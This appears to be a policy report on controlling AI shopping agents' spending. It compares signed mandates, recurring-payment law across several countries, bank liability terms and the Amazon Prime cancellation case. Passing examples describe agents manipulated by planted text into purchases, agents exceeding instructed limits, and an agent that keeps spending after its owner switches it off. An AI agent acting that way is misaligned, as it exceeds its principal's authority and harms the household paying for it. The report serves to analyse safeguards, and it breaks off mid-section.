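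Under Racioppi's rule, a grant that forbids a payment doesn't override one that allows it. Suppose the household adds a grant forbidding payments to the pharmacy but leaves the pharmacy on its *auto* list. A $30 order from the pharmacy now matches both grants, and the payment goes through because one matching *auto* grant is enough. To block it, the household would have to remove the pharmacy from the *auto* grant.

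Mandato also covers delegation between agents and revocation, both of which AP2 leaves out. An agent can pass on authority only if the new mandate is at least as strict as its own, so it can't turn *confirm* into *auto* by handing the job to another agent. The principal can sign a revocation. If its information about revocations is older than a set limit, Mandato blocks actions until it gets an update.

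Racioppi deliberately makes the rule language too simple for general-purpose programs, to keep authorisation rules from becoming programs that nobody can audit. A parameter constraint can require a field to equal a value, belong to a list, fall within a numeric range, start with certain characters, or be present or absent. Each check takes a predictable time, and someone can explain each condition in a single line.

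Mandato uses no language model in its decisions. A second model could read the basket and might well catch the cat food, but text that fools the shopping agent might fool the second model too. The household could still use a second model to raise warnings if it can block payments but not permit them.

### A limit on how much, but not on what for

Signed limits don't stop errors within those limits, such as the $48 of cat food. Racioppi accepts this and writes that constraints limit "authority", not "judgment".

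Defenders of signed limits can reply that the limits at least cap the damage. AP2 makes this argument about manipulated agents, since even their worst purchases have to fall within the signed limits. The household can lose at most $400 a month, and it can get some of that back by returning things. That's much better than giving the agent the full card number. But a cap high enough for a normal month's groceries also allows the agent to buy a lot of unwanted cat food, and if nobody notices for six months, the worst case is $2,400.

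The household could instead use AP2's product lists to specify exactly what it wants. If the list contains only dog food, the shop must reject a basket of cat food. This works well for dog food but is awkward for a weekly shop, because the basket has to contain everything on the list in the right quantities and nothing else. If the household lists milk, bread and eggs and the shop has no eggs, the order fails. The household can list acceptable alternatives for each item, but someone has to think of them in advance. An agent that can buy only a fixed list of products is also not much more useful than a standing order.

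A less obvious weakness of product lists is that an item's title, which people read, may not match its ID, which software checks. The agent drafts the list, and AP2 compares only the IDs. If the agent pairs the title "dog food" with the ID for cat food, the household could read the screen carefully, sign, and still get cat food. A trusted surface could prevent this by looking up each ID with the shop before displaying the item, but AP2 doesn't require that.

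A preference can work as a signed limit only if someone other than the agent knows the relevant fact at the time of purchase and a fixed rule can turn that fact into a yes or no. Only some of the household's preferences can meet both conditions.

| Preference | Can software outside the agent check it? |
| --- | --- |
| No more than $50 an order | Yes, from the payment amount |
| Only these three shops | Yes, from the merchant's identity |
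| Nothing nonreturnable | Only if the shop supplies its return terms in a standard form |
| Nothing containing peanuts | Only if the shop has complete ingredient data |
| The cheapest dog food available | Not reliably, since no shop or bank sees every rival's price |
| Only things we've run out of | Not without data from the household's cupboards |
| Snacks the children will like | No |

Better data would let developers turn some preferences into limits. AP2's sample basket already includes a return policy, "30-day returns", but none of AP2's standard limits refers to it. If shops agreed on a format for return terms, developers could add a rule that rejects nonreturnable items.

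Other preferences must first be translated into terms software can check. One of AP2's own examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if someone turns it into a list of acceptable seats or sections. The agent would probably write that list, and the user would see it when the agent repeats the request back. A user who doesn't know the venue well enough to notice a bad section would be trusting the agent's idea of "close".

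Some preferences can't be written as fixed rules, and they are a large part of why anyone would want an agent. If the household could write down everything it wanted, a much simpler program could do its shopping. The agent is useful because it can guess which snacks the children will like, and a wrong guess will usually be within the limits.

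## The case for recurring-payment rights that the payer cannot sign away

Signed limits can't stop every wrong guess by an agent, so the third proposal would give anyone who lets an agent spend for them the legal right to be told about payments, to stop them and, in some cases, to get the money back. The payer could not sign these rights away.

For decades, electricity companies have taken a different amount from customers' accounts each month without asking them to approve each payment. Customers tolerate this because they can tell their bank to stop the payments and, in many countries, can reclaim money the company shouldn't have taken. Supporters of the proposal see an AI agent as one more party that takes money repeatedly, and want payers to have the same protection.

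Supporters of recurring-payment rights want them to hold whatever the contract says, because the company that wants the money usually writes the contract. Otherwise, an agent provider could include a waiver of the right to cancel through a bank in its terms and conditions, and most people would accept it without reading. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it.

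US rules also stop lenders from making automatic repayment a condition of most loans, although a lender may offer a lower interest rate to borrowers who choose it. Under a similar rule for agents, a shop could offer a discount to customers who grant standing authority but could not turn away those who want to approve each order.

### Rules in four places

The table compares the rules in the US, the UK, the EU and India. They were written mostly for payments to a known biller, such as a gas company or a gym.

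| Rules | Grant | Limit | Notice | Stop | Refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Regulation E | Signed or similarly authenticated | No cap | 10 days before a payment that varies in amount | Tell the bank 3 business days before the payment | Errors and unauthorised payments only |
| UK Direct Debit | Instruction naming the biller | No cap | Normally 10 working days before a change | Tell the bank at any time | Full and immediate for payment errors |
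| UK continuous card authority | Consent and card details given to the seller | No cap | No general right to advance notice | Tell the card issuer or the seller | Unauthorised payments and unexpectedly large ones |
| UK variable recurring payment | Consent through a payment firm, confirmed with the bank | Caps per payment and per period | No general right to advance notice | Tell the bank or the payment firm | No equivalent of the Direct Debit Guarantee |
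| EU direct debit | Consent given to the biller | The payer can ask the bank for caps | Normally 14 days, under industry rules | Tell the bank by the end of the business day before | Generally unconditional for 8 weeks |
| India's e-mandates | Registration with an extra security check | Extra check above ₹15,000, or ₹100,000 for some bills | 24 hours before most payments | Withdraw at any time, with an extra check | Unauthorised payments, under separate rules |

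### The United States

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. When a consumer authorises recurring payments in advance, they must sign the authorisation or authenticate it in a similar way, and must receive a copy, according to *Preauthorized transfers* on eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation. A security code can serve as the signature, but a merchant can't authorise the payments on the consumer's behalf, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*.

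If the household pays its gas bill this way and the next bill will differ from the last, the gas company or the bank must send written notice of the amount and date at least 10 days before taking the money. The company can also let the household choose to get notice only of bills outside an agreed range. The household must be able to anticipate that range, and the CFPB suggests a range from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter bill.

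The household can block a future payment or series of payments by giving its bank a stop-payment order. A phone call is enough if it comes at least three business days before the payment. The bank can ask for written confirmation, and the order lapses if the household doesn't send it within 14 days.

The household can also tell the bank that the gas company no longer has permission to take any money. The bank must then block all future payments under that authorisation, and can't wait for the company to stop asking for them. This is probably the most useful right in Regulation E for someone in a dispute with a biller, because it doesn't depend on the biller's cooperation. The bank may ask for proof that the household has told the company too, and may let payments resume if it doesn't receive any within 14 days.

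### The United Kingdom

The UK's Direct Debit scheme relies on a guarantee from the banks. If a biller or bank makes a mistake, such as taking the wrong amount or collecting on the wrong day, the payer's bank must refund the full payment immediately. The payer can cancel at any time by contacting the bank, though the bank may want this in writing. The guarantee is an industry rule, but payers can't easily sign it away because it applies to every Direct Debit.

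The guarantee doesn't change what the payer owes. A phone customer who reclaims a payment of the wrong amount still has to pay for the calls.

UK law adds a weaker refund right that also covers cards. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payer can reclaim a payment that the seller initiated if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the seller took more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to ask, and the bank must refund the money or justify its refusal within 10 business days.

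Many subscriptions instead run on a continuous payment authority, which lets a seller charge a stored card repeatedly. The Direct Debit Guarantee doesn't cover these payments, but the payer can withdraw consent by telling the card issuer, without going through the seller. Any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised.

Variable recurring payments look more like an agent's standing spending authority. The customer lets a payment firm send money from a bank account within set limits, such as a maximum per payment, a maximum per month and an end date. The firm can then make payments without the customer approving each one. British banks first offered them for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and the industry has been extending them to bills and purchases.

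The household could enter its $50 and $400 limits, in pounds, almost exactly as it wrote them, and could end the permission through its bank. But the permission usually covers a known payee, and the household would give up the Direct Debit Guarantee to get those limits.

### The European Union

EU payers have the strongest refund right of the four. They can reclaim a euro direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. Under the directive now in force, the bank has 10 business days to respond (Better Regulation, *Requests for refunds for payment transactions initiated by or through a payee*).

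A separate EU regulation on euro payments also lets payers ask their bank to cap the amount or frequency of a direct debit, block particular billers, or accept only the billers they name.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current law. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. In early November, the regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, countries will have 21 months to apply a companion directive after it enters into force. The full package is therefore unlikely to apply before late 2028.

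The Council of the European Union's April compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the unconditional refund for direct debits but gives banks 15 business days to respond instead of 10. It also keeps the right to withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any future payment in the series is unauthorised.

The text's new rules on spending limits matter more for agents. Banks would have to let customers set a maximum per payment or per period, which could differ for each card or other means of payment. A bank couldn't change these limits on its own, and would have to refuse any payment that exceeded them.

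If a customer raised a limit remotely, the increase would take effect after four hours, and the bank would notify the customer immediately. This would give a household time to object if someone had tricked its agent into asking for a higher limit. Customers could shorten the delay or opt out of it, but those changes would also take effect only after the existing delay.

Payers can still sign away some of these refund rights. The text lets a bank's contract exclude refunds if the payer authorised the payment directly with the bank and, "where applicable", had information about it for at least four weeks beforehand. UK law has a similar exception. It shouldn't affect most direct debits, because the payer usually gives consent to the biller. But a household that set up its agent's authority in its bank's app might meet the first condition, and it's unclear how a bank would apply the second to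 groceries that the agent chose that morning. Lawmakers who want refund rights for agent payments that nobody can waive will need to close this exception.

### India

India's rules are closest to AP2's signed limits. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since 21 April, covers recurring payments by card, prepaid instrument and UPI, the country's instant payment system. A customer registers an e-mandate with an extra security check, typically a one-time code. The e-mandate must have a validity period, and if the amount varies, the customer can set a maximum for each payment.

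The first payment needs the extra check too, although the customer can combine it with registration. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 don't need it. The ceiling is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. A payment above the ceiling goes through only if the customer completes the check.

The issuer must notify the customer at least 24 hours before most payments, giving the merchant's name, the amount and the time. The customer can then refuse that payment or withdraw the whole e-mandate. Withdrawing or changing an e-mandate requires the extra check, which makes withdrawal slightly harder but also stops an agent from extending its own authority.

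Two less prominent clauses would worry an agent's user. One exempts e-mandate payments from any other limits the customer has set. An agent paying through e-mandates could therefore exceed the household's monthly card cap, and the e-mandate's own maximum applies only to each payment. The other clause lets issuers transfer existing e-mandates to a reissued card. This helps someone who has lost a card keep paying for insurance, but it also means that replacing the card may not cut off an agent.

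### When the agent picks the shop and the day

These rules work best when there is one biller. The simplest way to apply them to an agent is to make the agent provider the biller, so that it pays the shops and collects one amount from the household each month. The household would then have the usual rights against the provider. But the agent would already have bought the food by the time the household received notice of the bill. Stopping the payment wouldn't cancel the debt, just as getting a payment to a phone company refunded doesn't cancel the phone bill.

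The rights carry over less well if the agent pays each shop directly. Ten days' notice of a $46 grocery order would require the household to plan its shopping that far ahead. If the household agreed to hear only about payments above $50, it would never hear about the $48 of cat food. India's 24-hour notice would give the household a chance to object, but the notice doesn't have to list the goods, so the cat food would look like any other supermarket order.

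US stop-payment orders have a similar problem. If an agent decides to buy detergent and pays for it the same day, the household has no time to give the required three business days' notice. The household could tell its bank to block payments to the supermarket, but the agent could order from the pharmacy instead.

Regulation E's section on recurring payments may not cover the agent's payments. America's Credit Unions' *Preauthorized Transfers*, guidance from a trade body, describes covered payments as happening on a regular basis and excludes those that the consumer has to initiate each month. The household doesn't initiate the agent's payments, but many of them won't be regular. An order every Monday might count, but detergent ordered whenever the household runs out probably wouldn't. The section is therefore less likely to help users stop an unpredictable agent, even though they have more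 need to.

The UK and EU right to withdraw consent suits an agent better, because it covers a "series" of payments that need not be regular or go to one payee. If the household's permission to its agent counts as consent to a series, one withdrawal could make every later payment unauthorised, whichever shop the agent used. A bank might argue that purchases from unrelated shops don't form a series, so new rules should settle whether they do.

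Even then, withdrawal wouldn't cancel an order the agent had just placed. Under the new EU text, a payer can't revoke a card payment after giving the seller permission to take it.

Refund rights mostly don't cover mistaken purchases within the spending limit. If a shop charges $48 for $48 of cat food, nobody has made a payment error, so the Direct Debit Guarantee doesn't help. The UK and EU test for unexpected amounts doesn't help either, because the household often spends about $48. An EU household that paid by direct debit could reclaim the money without giving a reason, but it would still have the cat food and might still owe the shop.

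India's system suits the household's list of three shops. The household could register an e-mandate with each shop, and the agent couldn't use an e-mandate to pay a new shop for the first time without an extra check. But an agent meant to search the whole market for the cheapest propane would need the user's help each time it found a new supplier.

The right to stop payments seems the most worth adapting, but it would have to attach to the agent's permission instead of the payee. The household could then tell its bank to refuse the agent's payments to any merchant, whether or not the agent provider agreed. This is practical if the agent has its own card or payment token. If it uses the household's ordinary card number, the bank may be unable to tell the agent's $46 order from one placed by someone in the household.

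### Advance notice would make some purchases impossible

An agent that has to wait 24 hours can't buy concert tickets that sell out in ten minutes, and it might lose a good price on a flight. People who use agents to react quickly could reasonably object to any notice period.

Existing schemes are flexible about advance notice. GoCardless' *The Direct Debit Guarantee in Plain English*, a guide from a firm that collects payments for merchants, says that merchants and customers can agree to a notice period other than 10 working days. Stripe's *The Direct Debit Guarantee* gives a period of two working days. When a customer asks a biller to collect a payment, the biller can confirm the amount and date immediately. India exempts automatic top-ups for road tolls and its transport card from advance notice, presumably because drivers at a toll booth can't wait a day for a top-up.

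These exceptions show that lawmakers could protect payers without slowing every purchase, but payers who get less notice, or none, have less chance to object.

For routine shopping, a message right after the purchase that lists the goods and lets the household easily cancel before the order ships would probably help more than ten days' notice of the amount. Advance notice makes more sense for large purchases and those the household can't return.

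### Refund rights would invite abuse

An unconditional right to refunds would let a household eat its groceries and then reclaim the money. Sellers raised this problem when EU lawmakers considered extending that right from direct debits to all payments that merchants initiate. In August 2025, trade associations from across the payments industry asked lawmakers to drop the idea, according to Vixio, a regulatory news service. Atze Faas, a payments adviser at the retail lobby EuroCommerce, warned that it would "open a huge hole of problems", because card users can already dispute payments through chargebacks. The April 2026 compromise keeps the unconditional right for direct debits only.

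Direct debit schemes have ways to deal with undeserved refunds. In the UK, payers must return them if the biller asks, and a GoCardless guide explains how merchants can dispute invalid claims. Customers also still owe for anything they received.

But an electricity company has the customer's address, a continuing contract and a good reason to pursue an unpaid bill. A shop that an agent has used once may have little more than a delivery address, and recovering an unpaid $46 could easily cost more than $46. If many customers left such bills unpaid, the shop might refuse orders from agents.

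An unconditional refund therefore seems too generous for purchases from shops the agent has just found. A narrower right could cover payments taken after the household tells its bank to stop the agent. The bank could check the time of that instruction without judging whether the household wanted the purchase, and a household couldn't use the right to get free groceries from orders placed before it withdrew permission.

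### Cards and bank debits have different rules

If a US household gives its agent a debit card, Regulation E applies. If it gives the agent a credit card, Regulation Z applies instead, and it has no equivalent to Regulation E's stop-payment order. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, explains that credit card users can instead dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. A household that sent the cat food straight back might dispute the charge on these grounds. If it won, the shop would usually bear the loss.

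The debit card therefore gives the household a clearer way to stop regular payments, while the credit card gives it more room to dispute a bad purchase. Most people don't choose a card with this in mind, and an agent that picks the card with the best cashback could change its user's rights without telling them. Even merchants can confuse the two, and the CFPB's commentary makes an allowance for those that mistake a debit card for a credit card because the customer described it wrongly.

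Lawmakers don't have to keep these differences. India applies one set of rules to cards, prepaid instruments and UPI, and the UK right to withdraw consent covers cards as well as bank debits. Technical differences don't fully justify them either. If a US bank can't block a recurring debit card payment itself, the CFPB lets it use another company to do so, as long as the money doesn't leave the customer's account.

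The law firm Goodwin advises agent providers to let users easily narrow or withdraw an agent's authority, and to apply the change before the next payment. For now, this is only advice on avoiding disputes. Under a recurring-payment right, a household could demand the same from its bank, whichever card the agent held and whatever the provider's terms said.

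## The case for holding the account owner responsible

Under the fourth proposal, the account owner bears the loss from payments an agent has already made. A right to stop future payments doesn't settle that question. If a household lets an agent do its shopping and the agent buys $48 of cat food, the household pays, just as it would if it had sent a forgetful relative to the supermarket.

The household chose the agent, wrote its instructions and set its limits. The bank had no part in this, and when it gets a $48 request from the usual supermarket, it can't know that the household owns a dog.

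A bank that refunded agents' mistakes would have to recover the money, probably through higher fees or lower interest for all its customers. Most of them don't use agents. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report on US banks' terms, cites Sucharita Kodali of the research firm Forrester, whose data suggest that most people don't know what agents are. Suppose one customer in fifty uses an agent and loses $50 a year to its mistakes. Spreading that loss would cost every customer $1 a year, which is a small amount but hard to justify to the 49 who don't use agents. The losses might also grow, since owners who expected refunds would have less reason to choose a careful agent or set tight limits.

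Owners can also cap their losses easily. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports a suggestion from Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, that owners open a separate checking account for the agent and keep only a small balance in it.

Banks already apply this principle to people. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), customers are responsible for anyone they appoint to use their accounts, even for transactions they "did not want or intend", unless the law forbids it.

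But Wells Fargo requires each of these people to have a separate username and password, and it may offer tools to limit what they can do. It can therefore tell a daughter from her father and lock her out without locking him out. If an agent logs in with the father's password, the bank can't tell the two apart. Part of what the bank can't see is therefore due to how agents log in, and a bank that gave them their own logins would see much more.

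### What the banks' new terms require

Wells Fargo changed its online access agreement on 24 November 2026. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that it may treat requests from an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you". It lists the changes under Sections 15, 17(c) and 20(c), and reserves the right to block some tools.

The wording of Section 15 is stricter than the summary. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it as treating an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Wells Fargo doesn't review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated them. The bank's definition of an agent includes software with no autonomy, so it might cover a scheduled bookkeeping script.

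At Wells Fargo, a customer who wants to end an agent's access must revoke it properly and in time, keep proof, and show it if the bank asks. Until someone notifies the bank, the customer remains responsible for whatever the agent does. According to Colliander, the trade paper American Banker thinks Wells Fargo is the first bank to tie liability to proof of revocation. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when it happens.

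That is a good reason to require notice, but a weaker one to require proof. If a customer phones the bank and says the agent has to stop, the bank has the information it needs. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* (2024), a customer can already end a data-sharing arrangement with another company by notifying the bank and naming the company and the accounts.

Other banks made similar changes. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms of 27 October, a customer who gives an outside AI access to their account despite the bank's ban accepts all the losses, including those from actions nobody intended. Citi's November terms make customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed customers a similar message. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that PNC restricted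 unauthorised transfers and payments by AI.

Colliander notes that Citi's terms don't apply to its own AI agents. The exemption may be reasonable, since Citi can test and monitor those agents. But it also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's agent to a rival's, even if the rival's makes fewer mistakes.

*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress in September to act after federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance. In early December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers.

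### What US law counts as unauthorised

Regulation E, which provides the stop-payment order, also limits how much a consumer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. Under section 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other way into the account. This exclusion applies even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If someone lends a friend a debit card to buy lunch and the friend buys a television, the cardholder is liable for the television. The exclusion ends once the cardholder tells the bank that the friend may no longer make transfers.

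Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent may not be one. This probably doesn't help the household. If the agent is just a tool, the household made the transfer itself, and if the agent provider made it, the household gave the provider access. Goodwin regards the bank's position as largely settled, while Colliander points out that no regulator or court has decided whether an agent falls under the exclusion. Goodwin is probably right about ordinary mistakes, since both readings of who made the transfer lead to the same result.

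When a transfer is unauthorised, section 1005.6 sets the consumer's share of the loss according to how quickly they report it:

- **Within two business days** of learning that someone has stolen the access device, the consumer owes at most $50.
- **After two business days**, the consumer can owe up to $500.
- **More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement** showing an unauthorised transfer, the consumer can owe the full amount of any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

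These limits don't apply to business accounts. Goodwin explains that under the state laws governing commercial payments, a payment can bind a business even if nobody there authorised it, as long as the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the bank and the business had agreed on. A small firm that gives an agent its bank login therefore takes a much bigger risk than a household does.

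### Credit cards have a lower cap but a broader idea of authority

Federal law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, no matter how late the cardholder reports it. But a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had "apparent authority", meaning the cardholder's conduct gave others reason to believe the buyer could use the card.

In *Martin v. American Express*, a case from the 1970s, Martin lent his credit card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized charges didn't apply, because Martin had voluntarily let him use the card. An agent that ignores a $400 limit written only in its instructions could put a household in the same position.

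### What a contract can and can't change

A bank's contract can reduce a consumer's liability under Regulation E but can't increase it. The table applies this to consumers' bank accounts.

| Bank's term | Effect under federal law |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's instructions count as the customer's own | Mostly repeats Regulation E if the customer gave the agent access, but can't make a thief's transfers authorised |
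| The customer pays if someone hacks the agent | Can't raise the customer's share of unauthorised transfers above the legal limits |
| The customer is responsible until the bank receives notice | Repeats Regulation E |
| The customer must keep proof of revocation | The bank can ask for proof, but in court the bank must show that a disputed transfer was authorised |
| The bank doesn't review agents' transactions | Can't remove its duty to investigate errors that the customer reports |

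Much of what sounds harsh in the new terms was therefore already law. The terms that go further are largely unenforceable against consumers, and Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge this by limiting their terms to what the law allows. But a customer who reads in capital letters that using an agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never ask for a refund they are legally entitled to.

### A stolen credential

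Suppose a thief breaks into the agent provider's systems and copies the household's debit card details. The household finds out on Monday. The thief has spent $200 by Wednesday night and spends another $600 on Friday. The household calls the bank on Saturday.

The household never gave the thief access, so the transfers are unauthorised. The household owes $50 of the first $200. It could also owe the $600, because a call by Wednesday would have let the bank block the card, but the cap limits its total share to $500. The bank bears the remaining $300. If the household had called by Wednesday, it would have owed only $50.

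Citi's hacking term shouldn't change these figures. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a bank can't increase a consumer's liability because the consumer was careless, for example by writing a PIN on the card. Trusting an agent provider with poor security is arguably a more forgivable mistake.

The answer may be different if the thief tricks the agent into paying rather than copies the card details. A bank would argue that the exclusion applies and the household owes everything, because the agent made the transfer using access the household gave it. The household could reply that a criminal caused the payment by fraud, but it can't be confident of winning. It's odd for the household's liability to depend on the thief's method, because the thief gets the money either way and the household can do little to prevent either attack.

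### A mistake within the limits

The cat food purchase is an easier case under Regulation E. The household loses because it gave the agent access, the agent had permission to spend $48 at that shop, and the bank made no error. Wells Fargo's new terms add little here.

If the household paid by credit card, it could try to dispute the purchase, even though the shop may have sent exactly what the agent ordered. Goodwin warns that the option to dispute may tempt customers to present regret as a delivery problem, and that shops with too many disputes risk penalties or losing their ability to take cards.

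As of mid-November, American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger. Its offer weakens the argument that issuers can't sensibly insure agents' mistakes, but it doesn't show that every bank should be required to insure them, since American Express chose to take on the risk and can stop if the protection proves too expensive.

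The household could also claim against the agent provider, though few people would go to court over $48 of cat food. Payment law doesn't settle such disputes, so Goodwin expects courts to decide them case by case, based on what the user said and how the agent interpreted it. Its example is a flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only an hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a ticket has to be usable, even if they never said so.

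### A purchase after revocation

Suppose the household switches off its agent in the provider's app on Monday, but the agent still has the debit card details and spends $46 on Tuesday. If the household didn't tell its bank, the exclusion still applies and the household is liable to the bank for the $46.

If the household told the bank on Monday, Tuesday's payment is unauthorised and the household owes nothing, because under Regulation E consumers can be liable only for unauthorised payments made before they give notice. The household doesn't have to prove that it also switched off the agent. Colliander quotes Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, who wonders what happens if a customer can show they told the agent to stop but it carried on. For a debit card, the answer depends mainly on whether the customer also told the bank.

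Credit card law is less clear. In *Walker Bank v. Jones* (1983), Utah's Supreme Court held a wife liable for her husband's purchases even though she had told the bank to stop honouring them. He still had a card with his name on it, so shops had reason to think he could use it. To be safe, a household should ask the issuer to cancel the agent's card or token, not just say that the agent has lost its permission.

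### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

The rival to owner responsibility is the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". If a provider could prevent $10,000 of mistaken purchases with a $1,000 fix, it has a good reason to make the fix when it must pay for the mistakes, but may not bother when its customers pay.

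Wagman wants companies to settle liability for agents this way in advance, and points to the card industry's shift to chips. Before October 2015, the US card issuer usually bore the loss when a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the fake in a shop. The card networks then moved the loss to the shop's side if the card had a chip that the shop couldn't read. If the issuer hadn't added a chip, it still bore the loss. This gave both sides a reason to upgrade, and Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at US shops that had upgraded.

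The chip rule was easy to apply because anyone could check whether a card had a chip and whether a terminal could read it. There is no equally simple test for whether an agent should have known that a household didn't want cat food.

The owner is arguably the one who can most easily prevent unwanted purchases. A household can set a lower limit in a few seconds, and it knows things about its own tastes that nobody else does. If it asks for "some pet food" without mentioning that the pet is a dog, no engineer could have prevented the mistake as easily as the household. If providers had to pay for every purchase a user disliked, they would probably charge more or make agents ask for approval much more often.

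But an owner can't repair a model that misreads clear instructions. If the household asked for dog food and the agent bought cat food, the provider can find the fault much more easily, and one repair could protect all its users. The provider also runs the software that an attacker has to manipulate. Owners can choose a different provider, but few of them can tell which agents are reliable until something goes wrong. Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, argues that AI developers should bear responsibility for these losses, according to The Korea Daily, though he has an obvious interest in their doing so.

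Banks can't easily prevent mistaken purchases, but they can readily stop payments after a customer gives notice, especially if each agent has its own token. Faisal reports that Wells Fargo's agreement lets the bank require customers to register their agents. If the bank does so, it will find it harder to argue that it can't tell the agent from the customer.

Making the seller pay for a disputed credit card purchase fits the principle badly if the seller did nothing wrong. A seller can reasonably bear the loss when it hides its return terms from the agent, but it can't know what the household told the agent. Goodwin notes that large sellers can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent platform, while small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

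The owner should probably pay when the instructions were vague, and the provider should probably pay when its agent misread clear instructions or kept spending after the owner switched it off. The bank should pay for any purchase that goes through after the bank has been told to stop the agent. Dividing responsibility this way would require records of what the owner said and when, and sorting out small disputes could cost more than the purchases. For purchases as small as a $48 order, it may be cheaper to have the provider refund obvious mistakes, up to a fixed yearly amount, than to work out who was at fault each time.

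Current US law comes close to this for stolen credentials and for payments made after the bank receives notice. It is furthest from this when an owner has told the provider to stop but hasn't told the bank. The provider could easily prevent the next payment, yet the bank can charge the owner, who then has to recover the money from the provider under terms the provider wrote.

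## The case for duties on companies that profit when spending continues

When a household tells an agent provider to stop, the provider may have a financial reason to respond slowly, because it could lose a monthly fee or a share of each purchase. The fifth proposal would legally require companies in this position to state their terms clearly, remind people that they are still paying, and make leaving easy.

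Suppose 100,000 people try to leave a service that costs $15 a month. If an extra page of offers delays one in ten of them by three months, the company earns $450,000 from a page that took a few days to build. Each delayed customer loses $45, which is too little to sue over. Competition does little to fix this, since few people check before joining a service how hard it is to leave.

Supporters argue that the law has to govern the company that controls the cancellation process. Making account owners responsible for their agents wouldn't help, because owners can't change that process. A bank can stop the payments, but it can't end the contract behind them.

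Most of the evidence comes from subscriptions, which usually depend on a negative option. Under this sales term, the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to be charged (Rijo, *Explaining negative option billing*, 2026). An agent's standing authority is similar because the spending continues until the user stops it.

### How Amazon signed people up for Prime

The best-documented case is about Amazon Prime, a membership for free delivery and video streaming. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) gives Prime's price as $14.99 a month or $139 a year and its subscription revenue as $25 billion a year. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by how many subscribers Prime had.

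Most people joined Amazon Prime while buying something else. Before the final checkout page, Amazon showed non-members a page they couldn't skip. In 2018 the page had a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and a small blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The orange button started a free trial, which turned into a paid membership unless the shopper cancelled. Amazon put the price and the renewal terms in small print at the bottom.

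A shopper who clicked the orange button joined Prime even if they then abandoned their basket. If they went on to check out, the order total didn't include Prime, so they couldn't tell from it that they had agreed to a monthly charge. The FTC also alleged that people who wanted only Prime Video, a cheaper streaming service, got the full membership unless they found a "Change" button and switched plans.

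### Six clicks to leave

Joining took one or two clicks. From 2016 until spring 2023, leaving took at least six on a computer. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long and arduous war. According to the complaint, a member had to:

1. Open the account menu and find "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in the third column.
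2. Click "Manage Membership" and then "End Membership", which didn't end the membership but opened the first of three more pages.
3. Scroll past a summary of the Prime services they had used, with links to start shopping or watching, and click "Continue to Cancel" instead of "Remind Me Later" or "Keep My Benefits".
4. Turn down offers such as annual billing or a student discount, and click "Continue to Cancel" again.
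5. Choose between five options on the last page. "End Now" cancelled the membership immediately and "End on [date]" cancelled it at the end of the billing period, while the other three kept or paused it.

Cancelling on a phone took at least eight clicks over eight pages. People who had joined through a Fire TV, Amazon's streaming device, couldn't cancel on it.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington (2025) describes how the button on the first of the three pages used to read "Cancel My Benefits", although it only led to the next page. After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon relabelled it "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, but didn't make the change in the US until October 2022. Until then, an American who clicked the button and closed the browser could reasonably have believed that they had cancelled. An internal working group had told an Amazon executive in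 December 2020 that some customers were making this mistake.

### What Amazon's staff knew

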